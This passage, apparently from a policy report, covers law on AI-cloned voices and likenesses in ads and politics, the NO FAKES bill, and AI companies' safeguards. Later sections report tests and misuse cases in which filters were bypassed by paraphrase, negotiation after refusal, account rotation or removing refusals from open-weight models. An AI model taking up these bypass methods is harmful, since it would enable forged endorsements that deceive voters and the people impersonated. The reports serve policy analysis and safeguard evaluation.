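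The evidence on compliance is thin and mostly discouraging. The Wesleyan Media Project found a low labelling rate, but its count includes television and may include ads that didn't need a disclosure under the platforms' rules, so it doesn't measure compliance on Meta or Google. A fairer measure would be the share of ads requiring a disclosure on one platform that had one. Outsiders can't easily calculate this because public ad libraries show which advertisers made a disclosure, but not which ones should have.

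Fraudsters have no reason to tick the disclosure box. The Keir Starmer deepfakes among Meta's ads show that fakes can get through when advertisers hide what they are doing. Platforms could catch more undisclosed fakes by reading watermarks and signed records, but Indicator's tests suggest they often fail to do so. For now, the disclosure rules mainly constrain campaigns that have a reputation to protect and expect to advertise again.

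## What can the person copied do, and what do advertising rules forbid?

A singer whose AI clone appears in a properly labelled campaign ad may still be able to sue. American courts and legislatures developed most of the available claims to stop businesses from using famous people in advertisements. These claims are weaker when the person is obscure or the message is political.

### Using someone's identity to sell

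In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. Midler's side refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial didn't use Midler's name or picture. A federal appeals court ruled in *Midler v. Ford* (1988) that California law forbids deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

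The rule fits AI clones well because it depends on whose voice the audience recognises, not on how the advertiser produced it. But it doesn't help Ruth Keller, the imaginary retired nurse, because her voice isn't widely known.

A California statute also forbids knowingly using anyone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in advertising without their consent. The person can recover $750 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus the advertiser's profits from the use. The losing side pays the winner's legal fees, so suing over $750 is risky. The *Midler* court read "voice" in the statute to mean the person's actual voice, so an advertiser might argue that a clone doesn't count. That argument would fail if the ad also used the person's name or face.

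People who aren't famous have used this statute with some success. In *Fraley v. Facebook*, users sued because the site had turned their "likes" into advertisements shown to their friends. A judge let the case continue in 2011, accepting that an ordinary person's endorsement to friends can have economic value. Facebook settled for $20 million, and users who claimed a share got about $15 each.

Political uses are harder to challenge. California's statute exempts uses connected with a political campaign, and New York's covers only advertising and trade. These limits make sense because politicians could otherwise block attack ads that show their faces. That justifies letting a campaign show a rival's real photograph, but it is a weak reason to let the campaign invent the rival's support for something.

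An older privacy claim is less tied to commerce. In *Hinish v. Meier & Frank* (1941), a department store signed a man's name, without asking him, to a telegram urging Oregon's governor to veto a bill that threatened its eyeglass business. He was a federal employee and feared that apparent political activity could cost him his job. Oregon's supreme court let him sue for invasion of privacy. California courts recognise a similar claim when someone uses another person's name for an advantage, "commercially or otherwise". New York has no such general privacy claim, so someone might be able to sue over a forged letter in one state but not over the same letter in another.

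### Trademark law and defamation

The Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law, forbids using a person's identity in a way likely to confuse people about whether that person endorses a product. The singer Tom Waits, who refused on principle to make commercials, used it against the snack company Frito-Lay, which had used an imitation of his voice to sell corn chips. In 1992 an appeals court upheld his victory, including $2 million in punitive damages under California law. Courts can also order an advertiser to stop and to hand over its profits.

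The claim protects a commercial interest, so it usually requires an identity with some market value. That requirement can be hard to meet. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the case of the two voice actors whose recordings were used to clone their voices, a federal judge in New York dismissed the trademark claims in July 2025 because customers bought the voices for their sound, not as a sign of who stood behind the product. The judge let the actors' claims under New York's likeness statute, its consumer protection laws and their contracts continue, but did not decide whether Lovo had broken the law.

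Political speech doesn't always defeat a trademark claim. When John McCain's side used Jackson Browne's song "Running on Empty" in a 2008 campaign advertisement, Browne argued that people would think he supported McCain. A federal court in California refused to dismiss his false endorsement claim, and the case settled. But courts differ on this point, and a nurse who has never sold her endorsement would have more trouble making this claim than a well-known musician.

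A person can sue for defamation even if they aren't famous and the use wasn't commercial. They have to show that someone published a false factual statement about them that damaged their reputation, and that the publisher was at fault. For a private person, proving carelessness is often enough. Public figures have to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was, which is easier when the publisher invented it. Most claims over false endorsements fail because the endorsement didn't damage the person's reputation, and a claim over Keller's bus line video would fail for the same reason. A doctor who seems to recommend a worthless cure has a better case, since colleagues and patients could reasonably doubt the doctor's competence.

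### Newer likeness laws

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives everyone a property right in their voice and defines voice to include a simulation. The *Midler* court had found that California's statute did not cover imitations. The Tennessee act applies to anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised imitation or distributes software whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person without permission. Victims can seek an injunction, damages and profits, and record companies can enforce the rights of artists under exclusive contracts. The act allows uses that the First Amendment protects, so a political campaign could still raise that defence.

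New York's synthetic performer law mostly doesn't apply to copies of real people. Since June 2026, it has required advertisers to disclose conspicuously that an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 after that. The law defines a synthetic performer as one that viewers would not recognise as any identifiable real performer, so it covers invented personas. A clone of Tom Hanks comes under the state's older likeness law.

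Denmark's government proposed a broader right in 2025, as an amendment to its copyright law, and planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. The proposal would let anyone object to the publication of a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or other personal characteristics. The right would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. Because it isn't limited to advertising, it would cover a false political endorsement more easily than most American likeness laws.

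British law has no general right of publicity, but famous people can sue for *passing off*, which protects the goodwill attached to a name. A radio station altered a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine to show him holding a radio instead of a mobile phone. He sued and won in 2002, and an appeal court later set his damages at £25,000. The claim can help a celebrity shown in a product advertisement but would be of little use to an unknown resident.

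### Data protection

European data protection law covers information about people whether or not their identities have commercial value. A face, a recorded voice, a name and an address are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and false information about a person can be too. An organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use this information. The person can ask for its correction or deletion, complain to a regulator and seek compensation.

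The regulation gives some protection against a false political label. Austria's postal company used statistics to predict people's party preferences, and one man was offended to learn that it had linked him to a party. In his case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach of the regulation alone doesn't entitle someone to compensation, but that the harm doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. A person whose name appears on a forged letter could use the same reasoning to claim for distress.

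The GDPR doesn't protect the dead or cover purely personal activities, and it requires EU countries to make allowances for journalism and art. A regulator also has to find whoever used the data, who may be anonymous or abroad. Keller couldn't normally rely on the GDPR against an American campaign that copied her in the United States.

### The Federal Trade Commission's rules

An invented endorsement plainly conflicts with the FTC's endorsement guides, which explain how the agency interprets the general ban on deceptive practices. But the guides carry no penalties, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover money under the general ban. Specific rules matter because they let the agency seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

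A rule in force since October 2024 forbids fake reviews and testimonials, including those attributed to celebrities. A business may not create a testimonial that misrepresents whether the person exists, has used the product or had the experience described. A business that buys or spreads one is liable if it knew or should have known the testimonial was fake. Using an AI clone of Keller to claim that tablets cured her knee pain would break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers the fake David Taylor-Robinson, because a professor can recommend a probiotic without claiming to have taken it, but the general ban on deception would still apply.

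Another rule, in force since April 2024, forbids impersonating a government agency or a business, including its officers, or falsely claiming its endorsement. It would cover a fake US senator recommending an investment. When the FTC finished that rule, it proposed extending it to impersonating any individual. It held a hearing on the proposal in January 2025 but had not adopted it by the end of that year. To act against the impersonation of someone who doesn't represent an agency or a business, the FTC would have to rely on its other rules or the general ban.

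Only the FTC can enforce these rules, so the person copied can report a violation but can't sue over it. The agency has no general authority over political campaigns. Some state consumer laws allow private lawsuits, including the New York laws that Lehrman is using.

### What the NO FAKES bill would cover

The NO FAKES bill would create the first nationwide right over digital replicas. In 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a federal law that would protect everyone, not only celebrities. The current bill is the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026).

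The committee's text in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as someone's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers recordings, images and video in which the person did not perform, or in which someone has fundamentally changed a real performance. The bill would not cover a human impressionist, like the one in Ford's commercial, or any forged text.

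There are two ways to break the proposed law:

- **Sharing a replica.** A person or company may not make a replica available to the public without permission, if they know it is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out.
- **Supplying a tool.** A company may not offer a product that it designed mainly to copy specific people without permission, that has little other commercial use, or that it markets for that purpose.

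A company that offers a general-purpose voice cloner, such as ElevenLabs, would not normally be liable for what its customers make, so the person copied usually has to pursue the customer.

The bill differs most from election disclosure laws in that a label would not be a defence, so the "AI GENERATED" caption on the Schumer video would not have helped the Republican committee. An individual who broke the law would owe at least $5,000 per work, and a company that isn't a platform would owe at least $25,000. The person copied could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits if these came to more. Losing defendants would also have to pay the winner's legal fees, while a losing plaintiff would pay only if the lawsuit was in bad faith. This fee rule would make a case like Keller's much easier to afford than one under California's statute.

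The bill would also limit how people can license their likenesses. During a person's lifetime, a licence could last no more than ten years and would have to be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. An actor such as Simon Lee, who found his avatar selling lemon balm tea, could argue that a vague contract didn't authorise the advertisement. But these limits would apply only to contracts signed after the bill became law.

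The right would last for ten years after death. Heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if they showed recent authorised public use, such as commercially available recordings. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate could probably register and block new fakes until 2038. If a person's heirs never registered a renewal, nobody could control replicas of that person after the first ten years.

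### Platforms, notices and counter-notices

Under the bill, a social media platform would become liable for a user's post only after it received a valid notice or court order, or deliberately avoided receiving one. It would have no general duty to look for replicas. A fake could still get hundreds of thousands of views before the person depicted heard about it.

The process has several steps:

1. The person copied, or someone acting for them, sends a signed notice that identifies the replica and where to find it. They state in good faith that it is unauthorised and that no exception applies.
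2. The platform removes it as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible" and tells both sides. Platforms built mainly around users' uploads also have to remove later copies that match its digital fingerprint.
3. The uploader can send a counter-notice explaining why the removal was a mistake.
4. The platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the person who complained sues.

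Fingerprinting may not stop a determined forger. If a platform chooses a fingerprint that matches only identical files, a forger could get around it by trimming a second from the video.

An uploader must do much more to file a counter-notice than the person complaining must do to file a notice. The complainant can sign electronically, but the uploader must sign by hand in front of a notary. The uploader must also give contact details, which the platform passes to the other side, make a statement under penalty of perjury and accept the authority of a US court. Manatt describes the procedure as modelled on American copyright law, but that law allows electronic signatures and requires platforms to restore material within 14 business days if nobody sues. The bill sets no deadline and doesn't require the platform to restore anything. A politician could use a notice ten days before an election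 to keep a lawful parody offline until after the vote.

False notices would carry a penalty of at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as a deliberate falsehood. This should deter careless complaints from people who have money to lose, but it wouldn't compensate voters who didn't see a parody because of a false notice.

Platforms would also have a financial reason to remove too much. A platform that made a good-faith effort to comply would owe at least $25,000 for each unlawful replica it left up after a notice. One that made no such effort would owe $5,000 for every display or copy, up to $750,000 per work, a limit it would reach after 150 displays. The bill reduces the risk for a platform that reasonably believes something isn't a digital replica, but has no matching protection for one that recognises a replica and reasonably believes it is satire.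 A reasonable mistake about satire deserves the same protection, since it is often harder to judge whether a clip is satire than whether it is computer-generated.

The person copied could get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify an anonymous uploader by filing the notice and a sworn declaration. That would have helped Taylor-Robinson find out who was behind the TikTok account. But no judge would first have to decide whether the complaint had merit, so a politician could also use the procedure to unmask a satirist.

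### Exceptions and state laws

The bill exempts replicas used in genuine news reporting, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as fleeting uses. It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. A new film that cloned a voice without telling viewers, as *Roadrunner* did, would probably lose that exemption.

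The exception for commentary and criticism has no similar condition about false impressions. Senate Republicans could argue that a realistic clone of an opponent criticises that opponent, even if many viewers think it is real. The exception requires "bona fide" commentary, so a court could decide that a deliberate deception doesn't qualify. Until courts settled the point, campaigns and platforms would not know whether the exception covered such clones.

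The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, with large exceptions. It would preserve state laws that existed on 2 January 2025, including the ELVIS Act, as well as state laws on sexual or election-related replicas. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA praised the 2025 version for keeping existing state protections while setting a national standard. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objects that the current bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised". Bos is right that companies would still face different rules in different states. That mostly helps the person copied, because a weaker federal law could otherwise replace a stronger state one.

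The bill would also count as an intellectual property law under Section 230, so platforms could not claim Section 230 immunity from it. California's attempt to make platforms remove election deepfakes failed because of that immunity.

### Support and opposition in Congress

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, describes the decision as unanimous, but a voice vote doesn't record each senator's position. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that four members, including Texas Republican Ted Cruz, raised concerns, mostly about free speech.

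On 30 September Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block. Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he worried about satire from sites like The Onion and the AI images Donald Trump often shares. Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who sponsors the bill, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". An objection like this doesn't defeat a bill, but supporters then need scarce floor time for an ordinary vote.

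The exception for satire addresses part of Cruz's concern. An obvious joke in The Onion should be safe in court, although a platform might still remove it after a complaint. Trump's pictures of Taylor Swift are a harder case, because he presented material that was partly satire as a real endorsement. A law against false endorsements ought to cover that use.

Supporters argue that people should control their own voices and faces whether or not they are famous. Coons said the right should belong to everyone, "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington." Jeffrey Bennett (2026) presents SAG-AFTRA's case for the bill in *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound*. The union's open letter supporting the bill drew more than 16,000 signatures. The American Medical Association, the major record companies, YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI also support it.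 The bill largely spares general-purpose AI tools and protects platforms that respond to notices, which helps explain the technology companies' support.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Katharine Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, argues that it would add "another layer of internet censorship" instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. NetChoice also warns that platforms would remove lawful material and that creators would find the counter-notice system unworkable. The notary requirement and the lack of a duty to restore material support these objections. Congress could fix both fairly easily without giving up the consent requirement, by accepting electronic signatures and setting a deadline for restoring material when nobody sues.

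### One advertisement and one letter

Suppose a supplement company in California publishes an AI video, without Keller's consent, in which she is identified by name and says its tablets cured her knee pain. Separately, and also without her consent, a consultant sends a California air board a letter in her name opposing a rule on gas heaters.

| | Supplement video | Letter to the air board |
|---|---|---|
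| California likeness statute | Strong claim for at least $750 plus profits | Probably no claim, because the letter doesn't advertise anything |
| California privacy claim | Strong | Plausible, on reasoning like that in *Hinish* |
| Trademark law | Weak, because she has no commercial identity | No realistic claim |
| Defamation | Possible if the tablets are worthless and people think less of her as a nurse | Unlikely |
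| FTC rules | The agency could seek penalties, but she couldn't sue | Probably not covered |
| NO FAKES bill, if passed | At least $25,000 from the company, plus a way to get the video removed | Not covered |

If she lived in the EU and a local organisation had done the same things, data protection law could cover both. California's online impersonation law, which prosecutors might use against the consultant, also lets a victim sue, but only if she suffered damage or loss and can prove the same harmful purpose a prosecutor would have to prove.

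Keller would also find the supplement company much more easily than the consultant, because the video has to show customers where to buy the tablets, while the letter need not include anything about its real sender. Her best first step would be to tell the air board in writing that she didn't send the letter, which is free and could correct the record before the vote. A lawsuit could take years, and a court might decide that the use of her name on one letter was worth very little.

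## What do AI companies' models refuse to make?

Ruth Keller could sue over the supplement video only after someone had made it, and she could correct the record only after the air board had received the letter. A company whose AI tool the forger used could have stopped either forgery earlier by refusing to make it. Several large companies forbid most false endorsements, but some of their products will still make realistic pictures of people who never agreed to appear.

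### The written rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the version in force since 20 November, forbid impersonation, political campaigning and lobbying. They also forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A clearly labelled clone of Keller might not confuse anyone about its authenticity, so the clause may not cover it even if she never approved the message.

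*Political Campaigning Restrictions*, OpenAI's election help page, forbids fake endorsements, testimonials, voter letters and comments, among other uses. It defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A forged letter about gas heaters falls outside that definition, but OpenAI's general bans on impersonation and lobbying should cover it. Neither the help page nor the general policy mentions invented quotations, so a made-up quote in a leaflet would be banned only if it counted as deceit or impersonation.

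Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more permissive than OpenAI towards honest campaigns. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company's rules ban deceptive political campaigns and fake digital content meant to influence political discourse, but it treats creating campaign content as a legitimate use. OpenAI forbids even honest campaigns from mass-producing messages tailored to different groups of voters, whether or not a person reviews them first. Claude doesn't generate images, video or audio, so Anthropic's main concern is text.

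The other companies have published less about elections. In June 2026 Bernard found that Google's election statement did not discuss how the company prevents people from making deceptive content with its own generators. Google's general generative AI policy, revised in December 2024, forbids impersonating a living or dead person without disclosure in order to deceive. Meta's policy for Llama, its family of downloadable models, forbids creating disinformation, but Bernard found no information about election safeguards for Llama or the Meta AI chatbot. ElevenLabs had election rules and some safeguards. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had no clear election policy.

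AI companies don't always enforce their own policies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, got election disinformation images from the image generator Midjourney in 65% of test runs, although Midjourney's guidelines prohibited images for political campaigns. The Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to generate personalised campaign ads in about five minutes, although OpenAI's policy banned them.

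### Where a company can stop a request

During training, companies try to teach a model which requests to refuse. They reward it for declining harmful requests and helping with legitimate ones, until it applies the distinction to requests it hasn't seen before. A trained model can take a whole conversation into account, but it can't verify what a user says about anything outside it, such as a claim that Keller has approved a letter.

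Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model or comes out of it. A filter on requests can block a prompt or rewrite it, for example by replacing a senator's name with "a politician". A filter on outputs examines the finished text, picture or sound before the user gets it. Updating a filter is easier than retraining a model, so a company can tighten its filters shortly before an election.

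A voice-cloning service can check for consent by asking the speaker to read a new sentence aloud and comparing that recording with the voice sample. A forger who has only a podcast clip can't easily supply the recording, though a clone made with another service might pass a weak check. Even a perfect check establishes only that the person agreed to be cloned, not that they agreed to what the clone says. For example, the actors whose Synthesia avatars praised a military government had consented to being cloned.

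Investigators can also look for patterns across an account, such as a request for 5,000 letters in the names on a mailing list, since a single letter in a resident's name looks ordinary. However, the forger may have sent the letters before anyone closes the account.

### OpenAI's changing rules on real people

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) required any product that simulated another person to have that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "parody", but exempted chatbots of historical public figures. In January 2024 the company also banned chatbots that posed as candidates or government officials, Fung reported in *OpenAI sets rules to combat election misinformation. It’s been tried before*.

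OpenAI applied the policy within days to a chatbot that imitated Biden's primary challenger, Dean Phillips. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* quotes a spokeswoman saying the developer had knowingly broken the rules on campaigning and impersonating people without consent.

OpenAI relaxed its rules on images in 2025, when it released a new image model. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that public figures who didn't want to appear in the model's images now had to fill out a form to opt out. Joanne Jang, who had led the company's work on model behaviour, argued that AI lab employees shouldn't decide what everyone else may make. That is a good argument for allowing satire of powerful people but a weaker one for an opt-out, which leaves it to the person copied to prevent a false endorsement.

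The written guidance remained stricter in some respects. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), updated that July, told users not to edit images or videos of any real person without explicit consent.

OpenAI chose the opposite default for Sora 2, the video generator it released on 30 September 2025. Living people had to opt in by creating a "cameo", a likeness that other users could then put in their videos. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's *Usage policies* already banned confusing uses of a likeness. But users still made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in, and a company that detects deepfakes got around the restrictions within a day of the launch.

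After Cranston complained, OpenAI issued a joint statement that October with him, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Hollywood talent agencies. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* reports that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against copying people without their express consent and promised to respond quickly to complaints.

Dead people got less protection. The families of Martin Luther King Jr. and the comedians Robin Williams and George Carlin had also complained. OpenAI answered that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but it let estates and authorised representatives ask for a person's exclusion, so a dead person with no active heirs had nobody to request it.

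OpenAI has since discontinued Sora. Sora's opt-in rule was stronger than a labelling rule, but someone who opened a cameo to all users had agreed to appear in strangers' videos. Most people would not knowingly give such broad permission for political or commercial endorsements.

### Tests with real people

The longest of these tests ran around the 2024 US presidential election. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned 200 news headlines about eight politicians into 400 requests for a "photograph". They sent all 400 to each of three image services every week for 18 weeks, a total of 7,200 requests per service.

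OpenAI's service blocked 17% of the requests and rewrote the rest. Only 1% of the rewritten requests still named a politician, so its generator received a politician's name in only about 60 of the 7,200 cases. The blocking was inconsistent. When the service blocked one wording of a request, it blocked a paraphrase only 25% of the time.

Stability AI, another image company, blocked 15% of requests overall, almost all of them between two weeks before the election and two weeks after it. During that period it blocked about 64% of requests, including 96% of those about people on the presidential tickets. Since it could block almost all pictures of these candidates in the last week of October, it could presumably have done so in September, when people in some states were already voting.

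In autumn 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six generators to show 15 well-known people at a protest. This comes closer to testing false endorsements, because attending a protest suggests support for its cause. CJR gives results for five of them:

| Generator | Result |
|---|---|
| Grok | Allowed all 15 people |
| Meta AI | Refused only Taylor Swift |
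| ChatGPT | Allowed about half |
| Gemini | Newly allowed realistic images of Swift, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and others |
| Sora | Showed nobody without a tagged cameo |

Grok and Meta AI drew Zohran Mamdani so badly that the picture didn't look like him. Better software would remove that protection.

NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest image generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In an earlier test of 20 false news stories, NewsGuard got images for two from OpenAI's DALL-E, nine from Midjourney and 16 from Grok. The tests used different falsehoods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the large difference between OpenAI's two results fits its decision to relax its rules on public figures.

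Voices have had weak protection too. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six free or cheap voice-cloning services. Many lacked basic precautions, such as having the speaker read a statement of consent or collecting information to identify the customer. This is more serious than a generator's occasional mistake, because a service that requires no evidence of consent will clone the voice of anyone the customer has a recording of.

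### Tests of election falsehoods

Most of the other tests concern false claims about elections, such as claims that voting machines are rigged, and provide little evidence about false attribution. But they show that companies have made more progress with text than with pictures.

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center gave six chatbots false claims that imitated the views of people who deny election results. Ahmed reports that all six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the disinformation research group ISD, similarly found that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time.

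The Brennan Center then asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for generating fake evidence. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that most chatbots refused at that point, but Grok wrote all 100. Every image, video and audio tool the researchers tested produced convincing fakes.

Some of the refusals were easy to get around. One company's image generator left an incriminating detail out of a picture, but another company's generator added it. A slower version of ChatGPT would not produce a fake government memo without marking it as fictional, but the faster version removed the mark on request. OpenAI has since fixed that inconsistency.

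Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election*, repeated the image tests on six generators in October and found real improvement only at OpenAI, whose generator now responded to requests for election fraud images with cartoons. Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

This change is sensible, because cartoons make poor evidence of a crime. But OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the measure covers images that depict election interference or may discourage voting. A realistic picture of a singer holding a candidate's sign does neither. This probably explains why the generator improved in the Brennan Center's test but did so badly that same month in NewsGuard's test with candidates.

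In April 2026, Anthropic published results from its own tests of two models on 300 harmful requests about elections, such as requests for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%). Since Opus had no failures on the 300 harmful requests, its true failure rate on similar requests is probably below 1%.

The models did worse in longer conversations. When simulated users worked step by step towards an influence operation, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic adds monitoring and further instructions to the models it releases, but a persistent operator has better odds than a single test suggests.

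Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without a person directing each step. With safeguards and training in place, the latest models at the time refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half. The models' ability is now less of a limit on such campaigns than it was, so refusals matter more. These models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, so the results don't describe Anthropic's best current system.

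None of these results measures how often a model will write to an official in a resident's name without the resident's knowledge. A company could test this fairly easily by pairing requests for forged letters with requests for honest drafts that someone else will sign, as Anthropic paired harmful and legitimate requests.

### What investigators caught

Company reports on misuse describe people pursuing a goal, often over many sessions, which a list of test prompts can't reproduce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which used real identities.

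In one case, operators copied an Iranian activist's Telegram account and had a Claude-based agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise AI was involved. This kind of false attribution is unusually intimate, because people may tell an acquaintance they trust things they would not tell a stranger. The operators used the conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group.

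The operator of another account, which Anthropic linked to United Arab Emirates officials, wrote testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and made sure neither speech mentioned the Emirates. If the two people read the speeches and chose to give them, the words became their own, and the deception was in hiding who was behind the speeches. But the operator also used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation, which is false attribution whatever the speakers agreed to. Anthropic could not confirm whether anyone delivered the testimony.

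Refusals slowed some operators but did not stop them. Claude declined several requests from the operator of a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, at least one after identifying a document as political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform. Anthropic ended the activity by removing the account.

Bans also have limits. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Anthropic found a campaign of supposedly spontaneous tweets in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Sharing such warnings makes it harder for a banned user to start again elsewhere.

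OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who placed almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets under the names of seven invented reporters. The stories deceived readers and editors but did not misrepresent any real journalist. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can report the operations it missed, and Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases. Their reports therefore show that such operations are possible but not how common they are.

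### Four difficult requests

If a user asks for a comic speech in which a senator thanks oil companies for the warm winters, a model can reasonably write it and make the joke obvious in the speech itself. A label beside the text is less reliable because people can remove or ignore it, as Trump did with the "satire" mark on one of the Taylor Swift pictures he posted. A realistic video of the senator giving the speech calls for more caution than the text, and a cartoon would often make the joke just as well.

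A model should usually agree when a speechwriter asks it to write a speech for a client. OpenAI expressly allows help with remarks a person will deliver. The model can't confirm that the client exists, but a client who reads the speech and delivers it has adopted the words. The model has better reason to refuse if the user wants the text presented as a leaked transcript of a speech the client has already given.

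How a model should handle questions about the dead depends on the form of the answer. If a student asks what Abraham Lincoln would have thought of a modern tax, the model can answer from Lincoln's writings, say that it is guessing and mention evidence on the other side. An endorsement in a dead person's voice, like the Martin Luther King Jr. one that a Michigan candidate shared, presents a guess as the person's own statement. OpenAI's old exception for chatbots of historical figures suited classrooms, but it would have been a weak justification for a campaign advertisement.

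The hardest case is a letter for someone else to sign, because a son helping his mother write to the council could type exactly the same request as a forger using her name. The model can write the letter as a draft, leave the signature blank and suggest that she read it before he sends it. These steps add almost no work for the son, but they barely slow a forger, who can quickly add the name.

The number of letters requested also helps a model judge the request. An organiser might honestly want one draft for thousands of people to consider, and platforms such as CiviClick offer AI to personalise messages. But a request to invent a different personal reason for everyone on a list is much more suspicious, because the organiser can't know those people's reasons. A model could instead offer to write a short form that asks people for their own reasons.

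### How strict should companies be?

A company that refused to write any letter in another person's name would turn away carers, translators, secretaries and campaign volunteers, nearly all of them honest. It would also prevent little fraud. The broadband industry's campaign against net neutrality did not need a language model, and a forger can always copy a genuine letter.

Voice-cloning services have much less excuse for weak consent checks than chatbot companies have when their models draft a forged letter, because an honest customer can usually prove consent in under a minute by having the speaker read a sentence. Refusing to clone a voice without that proof would block most forgers who work from public recordings. Services should offer another route for people who can't speak clearly, such as the congresswoman Jennifer Wexton. They could check the person's identity and accept old recordings.

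Realistic pictures fall between the two. Journalists, satirists and critics have good reasons to depict politicians without asking them, and a consent rule would let politicians veto unflattering images. But few of those uses depend on the public believing that the scene happened. A company could allow recognisable caricatures freely and require consent for lifelike images in which a person appears to support something. The company would still misjudge some requests, because the meaning of a raised hand or a campaign badge isn't always clear.

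Companies should publish how often their models comply with harmful requests and how often they refuse legitimate ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so the 300 legitimate requests in Anthropic's test are valuable. Bernard also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures of political bias penalize models for refusing to discuss some political topics. This gives developers a reason to avoid blanket refusals, but refusing to fabricate an endorsement shouldn't count as bias if the model treats every party the same way.

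### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards work only if the company runs the model itself. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the numbers that the model learned in training, so anyone can run it on their own computer. The developer then can't see requests, close accounts or ask for consent. Users can leave out any filters supplied with the model and can often train it further to remove its refusals. Llama's terms of use still ban disinformation, but Meta would have to discover a violation from the finished material.

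In the Princeton test of image services, StarryAI blocked none of its 7,200 requests. It ran a modified version of Stable Diffusion XL, an open model that Stability AI had developed and released. Stability was blocking most requests on its own service just before the election. StarryAI could have added its own filters, but Stability's tighter rules didn't affect copies of the model that others were running.

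Voice cloning raises the same problem, since anyone can run a system such as ZONOS3-Mini on a laptop. A developer could reduce the risk by releasing a model with a fixed set of consenting speakers and without the part that copies new voices. That would also prevent honest uses of cloning, and others might add the missing part later, as *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* did for a video generator.

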